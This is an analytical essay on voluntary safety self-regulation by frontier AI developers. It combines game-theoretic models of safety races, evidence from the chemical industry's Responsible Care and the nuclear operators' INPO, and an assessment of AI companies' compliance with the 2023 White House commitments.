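Companies can have all these motives and still not restrain themselves. Suppose Larkfield has a single rival, Tarnbrook, also invented. Each must decide whether to install a safeguard that costs $3 million a month. Each company that skips it adds 10 percentage points to the monthly chance of an accident that would cost each company $20 million, whoever caused it. Every skipped safeguard therefore costs each company an average of 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million a month.

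| | Tarnbrook complies | Tarnbrook skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield complies** | Each loses 3 | Larkfield loses 5, Tarnbrook loses 2 |
| **Larkfield skips** | Larkfield loses 2, Tarnbrook loses 5 | Each loses 4 |

Larkfield is better off by 1 if it skips, whatever Tarnbrook does, because it saves 3 and bears only 2 of the resulting harm, while Tarnbrook bears the other 2. Tarnbrook has the same incentive, so both skip and lose 4 each, although they would have lost only 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline.

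An expected penalty above 1 reverses the choice, because skipping then costs more than the 3 it saves. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine *F* must satisfy

¼ × *F* > 1

so it must exceed 4, which is more than the safeguard itself costs. A voluntary body may not be able to charge that much, since its members can resign. If membership is worth 2 to Larkfield, the largest fine it would pay is 2, and that deters it only if inspectors catch more than half of all violations.

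The companies could also enforce the rule without fines if they expect to be rivals for a long time. Suppose each complies until it catches the other skipping, and then skips for good. If Larkfield skips, it gains 1 this month and loses 1 in every later month. Its expected loss exceeds its gain if the race has a better than even chance of continuing from each month to the next.

The size of the possible accident also matters. If it would cost each company more than 30, both would install the safeguard without an agreement, because each company's own share of the harm would exceed 3. If it would cost each less than 15, neither would want the safeguard even if the other promised to install it too. The public might still want it very much, but the companies don't count harm to everyone else.

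### Free riders, poor performers and paper compliance

A company that ignores a safety rule while its rival follows it is free-riding, because it benefits from the lower risk of an accident without helping to reduce it. It can do this by staying out of a scheme or by joining one and not following its rules.

Poor performers may have the most to gain from joining, since they most need the reputation and legal cover. If a scheme admits anyone and expels nobody, outsiders can learn little about a company from its membership, and careful members get less credit for their efforts. Lenox reports that dirtier companies tended to join the American chemical industry's programme.

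Companies can also comply mainly on paper without intending to cheat. Those that join for their reputation put their effort where outsiders will see it. McEntaggart and colleagues describe a voluntary environmental programme whose adoption was associated with some reduction in air pollution but no significant reduction in water pollution, which the researchers thought was less visible. An AI developer might similarly publish a careful safety framework but neglect to monitor models that only its staff use.

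Leading companies may tolerate all this because they have the most to lose. If an accident would cost Larkfield 40 and Tarnbrook only 20, Larkfield would install the safeguard whatever Tarnbrook did. Tarnbrook would still skip it and lose 2, while Larkfield would lose 7, of which 3 is for its own safeguard and 4 is for the risk Tarnbrook created. Lenox thinks the best remedy is expelling members that do not comply, which protects the scheme's reputation even if it does not stop the expelled company.

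### Doing just enough to forestall a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why companies might restrain themselves only up to a point. People who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so companies can discourage them by voluntarily doing enough that the law is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would prevent harm worth 10 to the public and that campaigners would have to spend 4 to get it. If companies voluntarily prevent harm worth 6, the law would add only 4, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners have no reason to start. The public is no worse off, because a successful campaign would also have left it with 10 − 4 = 6. The companies avoid the further measures the law would have required, and nobody spends money on a campaign.

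Companies do less when the threat of a law is weaker. If the law had an even chance of passing, they would need to prevent harm worth only 2, since a half chance of gaining the other 8 is worth no more than the campaign would cost. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases more when conservation groups had more members.

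The public loses if the companies break their promise. Campaigners who stand down in return for 6 and get 2 would have done better to fight, and they may find it hard to revive interest in the subject later. The people at risk may also have no part in the bargain, for example because they live in another country. And because the danger from AI may grow, a pledge that is adequate for this year's models could leave the public without a regulator when much more dangerous ones arrive.

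The theory assumes that companies prefer to avoid a law, which is not always true of AI developers. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company in Larkfield's position might sincerely want a law because it would bind Tarnbrook too. Or it might ask for one in general terms while opposing every actual bill, so its statements are weak evidence of what it wants.

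### What models of AI races predict

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled pairs of developers racing for a large prize. In each round a developer works either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is *s* times as fast. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most. Without an agreement or penalties, the result depends on the risk:

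| Risk of disaster, *p* | If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast | Best for the developers together | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/*s* | Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) | Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to work safely. The promise counts only if both make it, and a developer that keeps its promise can slow down a partner that breaks it. Developers that make no promise go unpunished. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to promise, keep the promise if the other side did, and punish cheats. Agreements with sanctions therefore produced more safe work where the developers needed it. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised to work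 safely but didn't. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although milder penalties worked less well in the middle range.

Whether a safety rule counts as the "over-regulation" in the title depends on whom a disaster harms. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, and the public is left out. Unsafe work therefore counts as best for everyone even when the chance of disaster is nearly one in three. That might be reasonable for a product whose failure would ruin only its maker, but not for one that could help start a pandemic.

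Two newer models assume that a disaster hits every developer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, always racing at full speed is no longer a stable strategy, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A pledge without penalties could help in that case by changing those expectations.

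Gan (2026) is less hopeful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

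| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows alone to the common rule's pace | 35% at the other two | Not reported | 57% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that holds back alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The September accord doesn't limit speed. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, though that would still be a large improvement.

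The two models' results differ partly because companies have different options in each. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace for the whole race, so it cannot respond to cheating by speeding up later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can, and that threat is one way to sustain restraint. Real companies can also respond to cheating, but only if they see it. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain in the middle range if firms can hide new AI models for a time before release. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time these models stay hidden.

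Larkfield's incentive to cheat depends partly on how long Tarnbrook would take to notice. If the race has an 80 per cent chance of continuing from each month to the next, skipping a safeguard is not quite worthwhile for Larkfield when Tarnbrook would notice after three months, but it is worthwhile when Tarnbrook would take four.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the most pessimistic result of the three models. In it, a company races if a total loss would hit it equally whether it raced or waited, because waiting would not protect it. This assumes that one company's restraint does not make the loss less likely, whereas restraint does reduce that likelihood in the other two models.

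People playing a simplified race behave somewhat as these theories suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 300 participants, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, better-paid unsafe ones that could cost them their winnings. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe steps. They chose them more often after their opponent had, and when they were behind. The second result came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing, so it needs repeating. The players also risked only their own winnings and had no shareholders or safety staff to answer to.

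None of this work can establish how likely a catastrophe is or whether a particular agreement will hold. Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from a published scenario and set the strength of the competition so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, a common rule cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly how far safety research has got, which no real developer does. Han and colleagues assume that a developer can slow down a cheating rival, but competition law would forbid many ways of doing so.

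### Few companies, a fast race and outsiders

The small number of frontier developers should make restraint easier. They can watch one another more closely than hundreds of chemical companies could, and each has a lot to lose from an accident anywhere. In the main version of Gan's model, two labs race much less hard than three, and the chance of catastrophe with two is 53 per cent. With four labs, all race as hard as they can, and the chance is 81 per cent.

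Fast progress makes a common safety rule harder to keep, because a threat to retaliate next year means little to a company that expects to have won by then. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its main justification was a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation fits the theory, but a company that simply wanted to go faster could have given the same one. By September, AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

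A common objection is that any agreement would hand the lead to China. To see when this is right, suppose the two-company example has a third developer, based abroad, that never installs the safeguard. It adds 2 to the expected losses of Larkfield and Tarnbrook whatever they do, so each would still gain 1 if both complied. The agreement fails only if the outsider also takes enough of their customers. Both companies would rather skip the safeguard once it and the lost sales together cost each of them more than 4. Measures that lose companies little business, such as protecting a model from theft, should therefore survive foreign competition much better than a long pause.

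Open-weight models reduce the benefit of a safeguard. If attackers can download a free model that is nearly as good, Larkfield's filters may prevent only half as many accidents. Skipping the safeguard then adds 5 percentage points to the risk instead of 10, so when both companies skip it, each loses 2. That is less than the safeguard costs, so they no longer have a reason to agree to a common rule.

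Sharing research could also weaken the motive to race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, and the model does not include the foreign rivals who would read what they publish.

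## Did self-regulation work in other hazardous industries?

Game theory can help predict when competitors will follow a common safety rule, but we need evidence from real industries to know how often they do. The chemical and nuclear power industries both wrote rules for themselves after a disaster, and researchers have had decades to study the results. Chemical companies assessed their own progress, while nuclear operators inspected one another and also answered to an insurer and a federal regulator.

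### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster, and required every member to adopt it. The program consisted of ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning.

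King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified actions to take but not the results to achieve. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association's stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. Partly because of competition law, the association took an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

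The programme might still have worked. Executives met often and could embarrass those whose companies lagged behind. Companies could learn cheap ways to cut waste from one another, and managers might come to share the values in the codes. But membership could also act as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look careful. King and Lenox wanted to know which effect was stronger.

### Two models, two answers

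American chemical plants have had to report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each substance by its toxicity rather than simply adding up pounds, because the database covers both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release, then scored every plant by how far its releases were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

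They then used two statistical models to test whether members improved faster than other companies. In the first, which adjusted for size, starting emissions and how well known each company was, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The second, a fixed-effects model, compared each company with itself over time to remove the effect of permanent differences between companies. In that model, membership had no significant effect.

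The second model deals better with the problem that members were different from other companies to begin with, but its estimate of what membership does rests on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not helped. They also had to estimate the size of plants in earlier years partly from a production figure that plants reported unreliably. According to later critics, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

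After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care sped up their reductions in toxicity-weighted releases, while members carried on at about their old pace. The industry's association could still have presented the programme as a success, because releases across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may still have helped by directing public pressure at the companies that had not joined. If so, a comparison of members with non-members would miss this benefit.

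### How selection effects mislead

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members and non-members differ before the scheme has done anything. Suppose that dirty plants cut their pollution by 10 per cent a year, because they have cheap improvements left to make, and clean plants by 2 per cent. A scheme that has no effect at all attracts mostly dirty plants:

| | Dirty plants | Clean plants | Average yearly cut |
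|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 2 | 8.4% |
| Non-members | 2 | 8 | 3.6% |

Members seem to improve more than twice as fast. The difference disappears if researchers compare dirty plants with dirty plants and clean with clean.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covers 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. It reports that air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s at plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care, and by 2.6 per cent a year at other plants. This gap doesn't by itself show that the programme reduced pollution, because members' plants were more than twice as large as the others, released about three times as much pollution per employee, and were more often in the dirtier branches of the industry. Federal law was also forcing plants that released certain hazardous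 air pollutants to install better equipment, whether or not their owners had joined.

Adjusting for size and location is not enough, because companies also differ in ways researchers can't see, such as how much their managers care about pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for factors that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This lowers Dow's costs of following the pollution code, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Researchers can then compare such plants with similar ones whose owners had no such reason to join. The method fails if Dow also takes the cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, and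 the statistical checks can't completely rule that out. For firms with a single plant, the researchers used other factors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

With this correction, membership did not reduce pollution. The central estimate was a rise of about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise, so any reduction was probably very small. Without the correction, a standard regression made members look about 20 per cent dirtier than comparable plants. Selection therefore made the programme look better than it was in the raw trends and worse than it was in the simple regression.

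When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect of membership vary over time, they found that members' pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher than at equivalent plants in some periods, enough to cancel at least a year of the industry's normal progress. They suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that some companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up. The increases were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than usual, so they are some evidence, but not proof, that the programme made pollution worse.

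Membership significantly cut pollution at only about 1 per cent of members' plants, so the average did not hide a large group of successes either. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better than the rest, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

Responsible Care was a response to an accident, so pollution may be the wrong measure of whether it worked. The same two researchers studied safety at 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They counted accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

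Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The programme's estimated benefit therefore depends on how many accidents members would have had without it. Their model puts that rate at 4.31 per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at non-members. Members did run larger and more hazardous plants, but that is a big gap to attribute to differences in which plants joined. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated benefit fell from 2.72 to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

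The larger figure is also doubtful because the model's predictions are inconsistent. Without membership, it predicts 6.70 accidents per 100 plants of the kinds most closely related to the codes, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the total includes the code-related accidents. The study also covered only 304 accidents, and its main result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is reasonable to believe that Responsible Care prevented some accidents, but not that it prevented two-thirds of them. Even the smaller estimated reduction would be valuable, since the researchers calculate that it saved $180 million a year.

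Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two results to who gains and who pays. An accident costs the company money in damage, lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents at little expense by giving safety more attention. Workers help because they are the ones who would be hurt. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, which was probably enough to get that attention. Cutting pollution, by contrast, usually means buying new equipment, and for many of the substances in the database, no regulation rewarded companies for reducing emissions.

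### What outside certification added

The association knew critics did not trust self-assessment. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association began peer reviews of its members in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

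In 2002 the association decided to require certification by outsiders. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the programme was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously and had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. Certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to get a certificate and had to renew it every three years.

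Researchers could now compare how members changed after 2005 with how other plants changed over the same period. This comparison removes the effect of any constant difference between the two groups. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

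The accident result is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), an earlier version of the research, had only 150 accidents in sixteen years. About 55 were at members' plants, and in two of those years members had none. With so few accidents, only a very large effect of certification would have been detectable. Members had also known since 2002 that certification was coming, so some may have improved before the "after" period began.

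The 2014 version also tested whether membership itself still reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, and found no significant effect. The programme may have helped only in its early years, when the memory of Bhopal was fresh. Or the rest of the industry may have caught up, which would be a partial success.

The pollution result is harder to explain away. It probably occurred because the certifiers checked management systems rather than outcomes, as do those who issue ISO certificates to AI developers.

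### The nuclear operators' institute

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had realised that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase that became the title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, because an accident at one plant could damage the reputation of them all. Japan, for example, shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident.

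INPO's inspectors visit every plant periodically. It also accredits training, analyses incidents so that other operators can learn from them, and helps plants that are struggling, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The operators' chief executives fill most of its board seats.

INPO gives those chief executives the results in private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they had to attend a meeting at which INPO discussed its evaluations of their plants. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units in Michigan, "and less so" at two of its coal-fired units in Ohio; the coal units' results would not be read out in front of his peers.

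INPO could also make poor performance expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes its link to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. An operator that leaves INPO therefore loses that insurance, whereas a company that left Responsible Care lost little except the association's other services.

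The NRC can revoke an operator's licence. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox note that it had twice passed an assessment to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Trout, relying on Rees, describes INPO using such a disclosure to get two top executives removed at a plant's owner.

People disagree about how much the regulator matters. Claims Journal, citing executives involved with INPO, credits peer review and chief executives' participation, and plays down federal authority and fines. King and Lenox think that INPO may have succeeded because somebody could enforce sanctions. Executives have an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation, but the two are compatible, because a bad rating is more embarrassing when peers know it could lead to a plant's closure. McEntaggart and colleagues add that INPO's leaders, former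 US Navy officers, had a moral authority that trade associations usually lack, since those associations exist to serve their members.

### Why INPO's effect is hard to isolate

Most people who have studied INPO think it worked, but the evidence on it is much weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. The main source is Rees's detailed account of how INPO operated. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, nearly all companies tend to join a scheme at the same time. That avoids the selection problem but leaves no outsiders to compare with the members.

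Comparing the years before and after 1979 does not help much, because so much else changed. Congress passed stricter safety legislation, the NRC began to enforce it, and operators had just seen how much an accident could cost.

Severe accidents are also too rare to count. Suppose that an industry with 100 reactors has one serious accident per 1,000 reactor-years, and that a new institute makes no difference at all. The chance of ten years without an accident is still

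(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37 per cent

so a clean decade would prove very little. Researchers can learn more from small failures, such as equipment faults and unplanned shutdowns, provided that these have the same causes as the large ones.

Other industries have nonetheless looked to INPO as a model. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that such a body would supplement strong federal regulation. The commission's final report discussed INPO at length, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

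### What reviews of many schemes found

The two industries could be unusual, but the RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) covered 161 voluntary schemes in many sectors and countries. The RSPB, a British conservation charity, was arguing against a government policy of regulating only when voluntary methods had failed. Its report scored schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many companies took part.

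Eighty-two per cent of the schemes did poorly on at least one of the three measures, and one weakness can be enough to ruin a scheme. Of the schemes assessed on each measure, 78 per cent did poorly on ambition, 64 per cent on meeting targets and 57 per cent on participation. The RSPB thinks the true failure rate is higher, because it had enough information on fewer than a fifth of the schemes to score them on all three.

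The RSPB campaigns for environmental laws, so its scoring deserves some caution, although academics from three universities reviewed a draft. More seriously, for the vast majority of schemes, the RSPB could not tell whether the scheme had caused any of the changes it saw. The 82 per cent therefore measures how schemes performed, and a scheme that met its targets may have made no difference.

Schemes did better when other policies supported them or the government credibly threatened to regulate. Of these schemes, 34 per cent scored at least moderately well on every measure the RSPB could assess, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. Another selection effect could explain some of that gap, if governments support schemes that already look promising. Even with government support, about two-thirds of schemes had at least one serious weakness.

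McEntaggart and colleagues' 2019 review cites a study of American industrial sites by Short and Toffel, which found that companies kept their self-regulatory commitments better when regulators watched them closely, while direct threats made no difference. The British press shows the limits of penalties that are never used. The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which covers many newspapers and magazines, can fine a member up to £1 million but had never fined anyone at the time of the review. Its rival IMPRESS met the stricter requirements of a public inquiry, but only some small and regional papers joined it.

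The review's best example of success is the British Lion mark on eggs, which producers introduced in 1998, when fear of salmonella was driving customers away. Producers in the scheme must vaccinate their hens, keep their farms cleaner, make eggs traceable and accept regular independent audits. About 85 per cent of British eggs now come from the scheme, and in 2017 the Food Standards Agency decided that vulnerable people could safely eat Lion eggs raw or lightly cooked. The scheme worked largely because producers needed to keep their customers, and because a laboratory can test whether the vaccine has worked. In recycling, paper makers regulated themselves better than PVC makers did because they could sell what they recycled.

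### Which conditions for success AI meets

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Lion eggs | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Most of the industry takes part | Yes | Yes | By output, not by number of firms | In some schemes |
| Someone can measure the result | Partly | Yes | Yes, but the codes set no targets | Rarely for the worst risks |
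| Someone else inspects | Yes | Yes | Peer review from 1996 | Only beginning |
| Failure has a cost | Licence, insurance | Lost customers | Little | In the EU and some US states |

Shared reputation is the condition that AI meets most clearly, but the chemical industry met it too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others in the industry after they created a self-regulatory institution. If members' pollution did not improve, the programme protected the industry's reputation better than it protected the public. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can defend its industry's reputation by trying to change public opinion instead of fixing the problem.

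There are few AI developers, just as there were few nuclear operators, but AI developers compete much harder. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so one could help another without losing customers to it. An AI developer that explains its best safeguards to a rival may help that rival release a product sooner.

Inspection of AI companies is improving, since the White House accord obliges six of them to hire auditors by the end of December. But each auditor may see only one company, whereas an inspector from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) compares a plant with every other plant in the country. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum "has a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

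The split between accidents and pollution in the chemical studies may be the most useful guide to what AI companies will do voluntarily. Some AI failures are like factory accidents because they hurt the company directly, as when a thief steals its model or an AI agent damages its computers. Executives will probably deal with these once somebody makes them pay attention. Misuse is more like pollution. When a stranger uses a model to write malware, the victims are usually outside the company, and filters cost money and annoy paying customers. The record of Responsible Care gives little reason to expect much improvement on misuse without outside pressure.

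The RSPB considers voluntary schemes unsuitable where nearly everyone must take part, or where the risks are irreversible or poorly understood. Both conditions apply to the worst risks from frontier AI. The RSPB does consider such schemes useful as a temporary way to test rules before a government adopts them.

The successful schemes also began after a scare. Congress made American nuclear operators jointly liable for one another's worst accidents in 1975, but they did not create INPO until after Three Mile Island. Trout attributes the delay partly to operators having to pay only after an accident. He proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes in advance, ideally through an insurer that they jointly own and that would inspect them all. He accepts that insurers would find the risks hard to price. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not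 fund the research.

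## Have AI companies kept their commitments?

The available evidence suggests that AI companies usually keep promises to release documents and join groups. They less often test for every danger they said they would, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. This evidence is limited because researchers have mostly had to compare the promises with what the companies chose to publish. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar limitation, since its members assessed themselves for sixteen years before the chemical association required outside certification. The White House accord of September 2026 is too new to judge because its first deadlines have not yet passed.

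### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check of any AI pledge so far. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example, the indicators are whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its bounty programme covers AI systems.

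The researchers gave the sixteen companies 480 scores in total. For each score, they looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and justified each score with a quotation, and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

A company's overall score is the share of indicators it satisfied. OpenAI satisfied 25, so it scored

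25 ÷ 30 = 83.3 per cent

which was the highest result. Its five misses included reporting its model's limitations and having a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was 53 per cent.

| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
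|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half the companies had no such models and passed automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had enough resources or authority |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; 2 shared non-public information with the government |
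| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders for finding flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least 10 companies scored zero |

Protecting model weights has the lowest average score under either of the paper's two figures, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The figures differ because the paper scores one company, Palantir, inconsistently. The detailed tables credit Palantir with all three indicators, which produces the higher figure, but the text lists it among eleven companies with zero, which produces the lower one. The lower figure seems more likely to be correct, because the text also says that no company got full marks, and the overall score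 it gives Palantir is too low to include the three extra points.

The high score for marking content is partly an artefact of the scoring, because eight of the sixteen companies made no image or sound models and so satisfied all four indicators without doing anything. Those four indicators are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent, better than for any other promise. Every company also got a point for joining a forum, because all sixteen belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

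Other scores may be too low. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights very well and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. But that risk doesn't fully excuse silence, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described some of their protections.

Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how well a company does something. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The overall score weights every indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for finding flaws, with two.

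The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about half, since roughly half the final scores were positive. The scorers disagreed on the other 117 largely because the commitments were so vague. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to come from differences of interpretation.

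Companies that signed earlier did better. The first seven averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's business better.

### What the companies said, and how little the wording required

Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the researchers rejected some of their claims. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bounty programme without saying that it covered AI. Anthropic has a page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it. The researchers don't accept every entry as proof, but they recommend that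 other companies publish similar pages.

A lenient reader could give the companies much better marks. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that did not pay for jailbreaks, but the promise was worded so loosely that these programmes arguably complied.

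Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the commitments. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a step towards self-copying. Amazon's head of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, defended the commitments more generally as a foundation for the industry's later work with governments.

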